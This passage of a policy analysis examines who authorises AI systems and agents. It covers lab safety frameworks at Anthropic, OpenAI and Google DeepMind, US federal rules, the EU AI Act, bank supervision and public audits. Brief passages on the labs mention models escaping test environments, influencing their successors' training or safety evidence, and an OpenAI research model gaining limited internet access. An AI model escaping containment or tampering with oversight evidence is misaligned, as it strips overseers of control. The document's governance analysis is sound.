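Independent certification bodies, not ISO, audit organisations against the standard. A certificate means the auditors found that the management system conformed to the standard within a stated scope. It is not evidence that a particular agent is reliable or that its limits are sensible. The organisation chooses the scope, so a certificate for the fraud team's software does not cover refunds. Auditors work from samples and usually return once a year, but a product team may change an agent's prompt every week. A prospective customer should therefore ask for the scope and the list of excluded controls along with the certificate.

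NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify that organisations follow it. It lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", an organisation documents who does what in managing AI risk, defines people's roles in overseeing AI systems, and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about that risk. Under "manage", it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, and assigns responsibility for switching off a system that departs from its intended use.

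The NIST framework covers both approval and withdrawal, but leaves each organisation to decide who has these powers and how much risk to accept. A company could follow the framework with a signed limit for every class of decision, or with just a page of job titles.

### How common such records are

There is a lack of good survey data on how many organisations have defined what their AI systems may decide. Singapore's case studies cannot show how common this is, because the companies in them agreed to describe their practices and are probably better organised than most. Buiting's questionnaire covered only six consultants at one firm. Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would not help much either, since a certified company may not have set limits for individual agents.

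Researchers surveying companies about accountability for AI would do better to pick an agent already in use and ask who approved it, what it may not do and who can suspend it, then ask to see the document. If they asked only whether a company has "clear accountability for AI", too many companies would probably say yes.

### Training, internal use and release

AI laboratories use agents in their own offices, like other companies, but they also have to decide whether to train a more capable model, let staff use it, and release it. People make these decisions about a model, so a laboratory's safety framework resembles the column in the marketplace's approval schedule that lists who may grant authority. The framework does not set out what an agent may do for a particular team.

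Each step carries a different risk. A model in training may escape its test environment. A model used internally could influence how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. After release, outsiders can try to misuse the model. The table summarises the main arrangements at three laboratories.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses or recommends | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare a safety case |
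| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| Who oversees the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve in some cases | A safety committee of the board | An internal safety council reviews how staff apply the framework |
| Training | The same two people approve development plans | Safeguards during development for the most dangerous models | Stronger security at set capability levels |
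| Internal use | The same two people approve, with later public analysis of the riskiest models | Review before staff use | Safety case for some large-scale uses |
| Release | The same two people approve | Review before release | Safety case if the model has reached a set capability level |

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it may proceed. The procedure has no step for resolving a disagreement between the two.

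The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. Both must explicitly approve it if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Requiring more senior approval here makes sense because a company in a race will find that argument tempting. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

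However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer is one of the two people who would lose the final say under the rule on marginal risk, and can therefore influence whether that rule applies. Anthropic handles redactions better, because the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each judge a public report to be "significantly redacted". If the report covers highly capable models, that judgement makes an outside review compulsory. In April, the Trust gained the power to request such reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

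Staff can begin using a new model before the public learns of its risks. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers limit how far any employee, including the chief executive, can get round the rules on internal use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

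### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two documents the group works from, one on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and one on how well its safeguards work. The group assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

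The threshold a model reaches determines which decisions the rules cover. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to deploy the model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance.

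In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, should continue without structured safety documentation. The company said it was still building towards full safety cases.

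OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds a review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The remaining delay is in deciding to give that order, so an authorisation record should name several people who can give it.

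OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have more than an oversight role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says this committee of the nonprofit's board "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. The campaign's doubt is reasonable, because the committee can do little with that power if it learns about problems too late.

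### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives these decisions to groups instead of individual officers. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless further precautions are taken. The February 2025 version named three internal councils that might approve the response when a model neared such a level. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also periodically review how staff applied the framework.

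In the September 2025 version, the company extended its safety-case reviews from external launches to some large-scale internal uses, such as those involving models that could speed up AI research. These uses are now reviewed before they begin, whereas much of the public scrutiny at Anthropic comes afterwards. But responsibility is harder to trace when several councils share it than when one officer holds it, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

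### What the laboratories publish

The laboratories publish their rules and much of their evidence, but less about how they reached individual decisions. Anthropic redacts parts of the Risk Reports it publishes, marks each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the final version in full. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer pass colleagues' criticisms of the report to the board and the Trust, but Anthropic does not promise to publish them. Outsiders can therefore learn who had to approve a model, but may not learn what objections the approvers heard.

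OpenAI also publishes more than one account of its rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risk assessment for legal purposes, because some laws now require published frameworks. When releasing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework also included internal practices that go beyond those requirements. The legal document alone therefore gives an incomplete picture of how the company makes decisions.

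Laboratories decide how much outside evaluators can see and publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that its pilot programme looked much more restrictive than that. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication.

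Under its scaling policy, Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may affect the next decision but comes too late to serve as a check on the current one. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

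Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. An earlier internal review found procedural lapses, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

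## How regulators and auditors use authorisation records

Anthropic commissions the yearly check on its own procedures, but regulators and public auditors can examine an organisation without being invited. They can require approval before an AI system runs, make the organisation publish who approved it, read the records during an inspection, or consult them after something has gone wrong. Hardly any laws require an authorisation record by that name, and authorities mostly work from partial substitutes, such as impact assessments, public inventories and managers' job descriptions.

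### Approval before use

Few authorities approve individual uses of AI themselves, but the EU's AI Act requires approval for some police searches that use AI to find a suspect's face in recorded video. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the Act's rules for deployers, police who run such a targeted search must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative body whose rulings a court can review. If refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data. They need no authorisation for an initial identification based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption may well cover a common case, a face on a shop's security camera, so the rule could restrain police less than it seems to.

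More often, a government tells organisations to approve their own systems and prescribes how, as Canada's directive does. US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that Vought (2025) issued as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards.

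Before a high-impact use begins, the agency tests the system and writes an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, likely effects and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. This process produces something close to an authorisation record, though agencies need not list what the AI may and may not decide. The memorandum also keeps the acceptance of risk separate from the existing process for authorising information systems, a distinction similar to the one between authority and technical permission.

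Vought wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept risks, but reserves waivers for each agency's chief AI officer. The officer may waive a requirement for a particular system only after a written finding that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary. The National Archives goes further and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

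A waiver is only one of three ways to avoid the requirements.

| Route | Who decides | What the agency can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Chief AI officer, personally | The requirements named in the waiver |
| Pilot of limited scale and duration | Chief AI officer, who certifies it | All the minimum safeguards, except where they are practicable |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use does not qualify | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | All the minimum safeguards |

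A finding that an AI use is not high-impact is easier to get than a waiver and removes more requirements. The chief AI officer can overturn the finding at any time, but nobody has to renew it each year. Agencies seem to favour such findings. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 of them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. That waiver covers a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department classifies as not high-impact anyway. A low number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements.

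Many agencies justified their findings by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover many systems that give only trivial help.

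The memorandum lists pre-employment screening among the uses of AI presumed to be high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The classification depends on whether a ranking is the principal basis for rejecting someone. That depends on how recruiters use the ranking, just as the role of SCHUFA's credit scores depended on how lenders used them. An agency could support a finding that its software is not high-impact by recording how often recruiters pick candidates the software ranked low.

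### Publication

US agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the inventories for 2025, in which 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact. The inventories lacked some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Agencies first published these inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline for having the safeguards in place, so missing information did not always mean that an agency had broken the rules.

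Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses with entries from the year before. Thirty-two had lost their high-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and eight had gained one. Most of the high-risk uses kept their label and stayed subject to the rules attached to it. However, agencies report their own uses, and some do not give each use a permanent identifier, so a system is hard to track once someone renames it.

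Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services were among those that neither replied nor posted an update.

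The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An inventory with no high-impact entries may mean that an agency has no risky uses of AI or that it hasn't checked properly.

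New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

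Those figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might be ignoring the law, might have no such tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters keep enough discretion. Outsiders cannot tell which, because an employer that considers itself exempt need not publish its reasons. The federal memorandum is better on this point because agencies must explain in writing why a presumed high-impact use does not qualify, which let analysts count 110 exclusions and question them.

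The Dutch Court of Audit checked the country's public register of government algorithms against the AI that agencies were using. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it asked 70 organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems in use or on trial. Only about 5% of the systems were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Registration was not yet compulsory, which mostly explains the low rate, so the missing risk assessments are more worrying.

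Three US states have laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, to publish information. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, does so at the start of 2027.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer can comply by describing a committee, without revealing who approved a particular model or who objected. New York's law also relies on a published framework, but it requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports could reveal a bad decision sooner,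 but they don't have to identify the person who made it.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors can see the signatures approving a release, they can compare the company's stated procedure with what its executives did. The public will learn only what the auditors and the company disclose.

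California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. If a framework requires two named officers to approve every release, one missing signature is a breach, whereas a promise that "leadership" will review the model is hard to break. Anthropic's policy specifies two approving officers by job title, while OpenAI's refers to its leadership, so Anthropic's more informative policy exposes it to greater legal risk.

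### Inspection

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on inspection by national authorities. Most of the duties that generate records apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or decide on public benefits. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the marketplace's refund agent.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, explains that Article 14 requires the provider to supply the means of oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence,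 training and authority to use them.

Article 26 also entitles these people to the "necessary support". An inspector could argue that a reviewer with 48 seconds for each case has authority but no support, and the experiments on human oversight would support that argument. But the Article sets no minimum time and does not explicitly tell deployers to record whom they have assigned. Some compliance advice goes further than the law. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14* interprets the duty as requiring named people with documented competence and an escalation path, which is sensible practice.

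The Act requires providers to document much more. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 parts of a quality management system, including testing, risk management and incident reporting. The thirteenth is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for all the parts. For a recruitment tool, this framework would show who at the software company approves a new version, but an authorisation record is meant to show who at the employer decided that the tool could reject applicants. Financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following existing EU rules on internal governance.

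*Annex VII* of the EU AI Act describes a procedure in which an outside body examines the provider's quality management system and then monitors it. It applies mainly to biometric systems. Providers of most other high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to read the accountability framework may be an inspector who already suspects a problem.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed them partly because the technical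 standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a 2025 draft on the same subject that would have companies assign responsibility to top management.

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the algorithms' governance, data, privacy and security. Three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance to the risk of unauthorised access. The auditors chose algorithms that affect people, so the failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms.

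Bank supervisors have examined how banks use models for much longer, and they disagree about AI agents. In the United States, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance from three federal banking regulators on 17 April, replacing the 2011 version. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the guidance as excluding generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore normally cover a conventional statistical fraud score, but not an agent that reads the score and freezes the account.

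The US guidance leaves out AI agents, but it says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything it excludes, according to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by a software vendor. An examiner can therefore still ask who authorised an agent, but has no common standard for judging the answer. For the models the guidance does cover, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but only if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The regulators also promised to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, a request that CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described as planned in July.

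Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists "clear accountabilities" among the main expectations, and institutions may adapt their approach to their level of risk. A bank remains accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

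The guidelines are general, and MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). MAS is also working on customers' agents. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) describes plans for a common "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank check an agent's identity and authority. When a customer gives an agent a password instead, the agent looks like the customer to the bank. The protocol would in effect give the bank a small authorisation record for each agent.

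### After something goes wrong

Britain's financial regulators focus first on the person responsible rather than the system. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator normally has to approve someone before they take a top post, such as chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they answer for, and banks also keep a map showing how these statements fit together.

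If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area and take action against them. To do so, it has to show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. A manager with good records of limits, tests and reviews can therefore defend themselves much more easily than one without them.

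In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately supervised its main supplier, and had too easily accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready. No AI was involved, but an executive who accepts a vendor's word that an AI agent is safe would be in a similar position. Such fines are rare, so the regime probably influences managers more through the threat of a fine than through actual cases.

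The regime has no separate post for AI. Responsibility for a bank's refund agent might fall to the chief operating officer, the chief risk officer or the head of retail banking, and a statement of responsibilities written before the bank had agents may not make clear which. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain more clearly who should answer for harm caused through AI. In the meantime, a bank can name the senior manager in each agent's authorisation record and check that the name matches the statement of responsibilities.

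For a public body, a later dispute may depend on whether anyone made a decision at all, as it did in *Pintarich*. *Accountability*, part of the Australian Government's guidance to agencies, suggests that each agency define how it or the relevant decision-maker keeps ultimate responsibility when AI analyses data or recommends an outcome. When designing a system, an agency should consider whether the system fits both the legislation that gives the decision-maker authority and the limits of the decision-maker's discretion. It should also consider whether the decision-maker will weigh everything the law requires and can override the AI.

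For a running system, the guidance covers the information officials need and the records they will keep of their reasoning wherever a decision calls for judgement. These records help people contest decisions. They also give a court more information than an approval log, which shows that somebody clicked "approve" but not what they considered. But if the AI also drafts the reasons, the record may show only what the AI considered.

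Robodebt lacked an initial check of the legislation. But the guidance says only that agencies "should consider" these mechanisms, so an agency could decide against them without breaching it.

The EU's rules will also help regulators and auditors reconstruct what happened. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. Deployers must immediately report any serious incident they identify, and must suspend the system if they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk. Six months could be too short for someone who learns only later that software rejected their application. The duty to suspend would work better if companies recorded who may switch a system off, since staff could otherwise lose hours finding out.

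### Paperwork and inspection

Critics argue that record-keeping rules reward companies for producing documents. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic because they allowed more time without fixing the rules. Such requirements are easier to defend if the documents lead to better decisions, but there is little evidence so far on whether they do.

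The audits do support a narrower complaint that authorities often check whether information is present but not whether it is useful, so a complete record can still leave the public unable to judge whether a tool works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the inventory gives little detail about how immigration-enforcement tools perform.

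Inspectors can do little without records. GAO spent 18 months examining how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled data at federal agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that GAO reviewed six agencies and could not establish how much access the team had or whether staff had followed security rules. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage with the audit. The audit concerned access to data, not AI, and some of the missing records may exist. But an auditor trying to find out who had let an AI agent into a benefits database would face the same obstacle, so any duty to keep records should include a duty to give them to auditors.

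Documentation duties can also change what organisations do. Around the April deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency instead relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Relabelling may have been right in these cases, since "high-impact" is an odd label for a general office assistant. Outsiders could notice and question the changes only because the agencies had published both versions of their inventories.

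Matching duties to risk would avoid some of the burden. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, supports this approach and cites a proposal for a basic standard for every system, with extra obligations for riskier ones. A refund agent might then need only an owner, a list of permitted actions and a spending cap, while a system that decides on benefits would also need an independent review. As with Canada's questionnaire, however, this gives organisations more reason to argue for a low rating. Regulators should therefore ask for the reasons behind low ratings and check a sample of them as carefully as they check high-risk systems.

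Inspectors also need to look beyond the documents an organisation chooses to show them. New York's state comptroller did this in a December 2025 audit of how the city enforces its hiring-algorithm law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's enforcement also had two problems that more forms from employers would not have fixed. It relied heavily on complaints, although candidates often cannot tell that software has screened them, and helpline operators misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.
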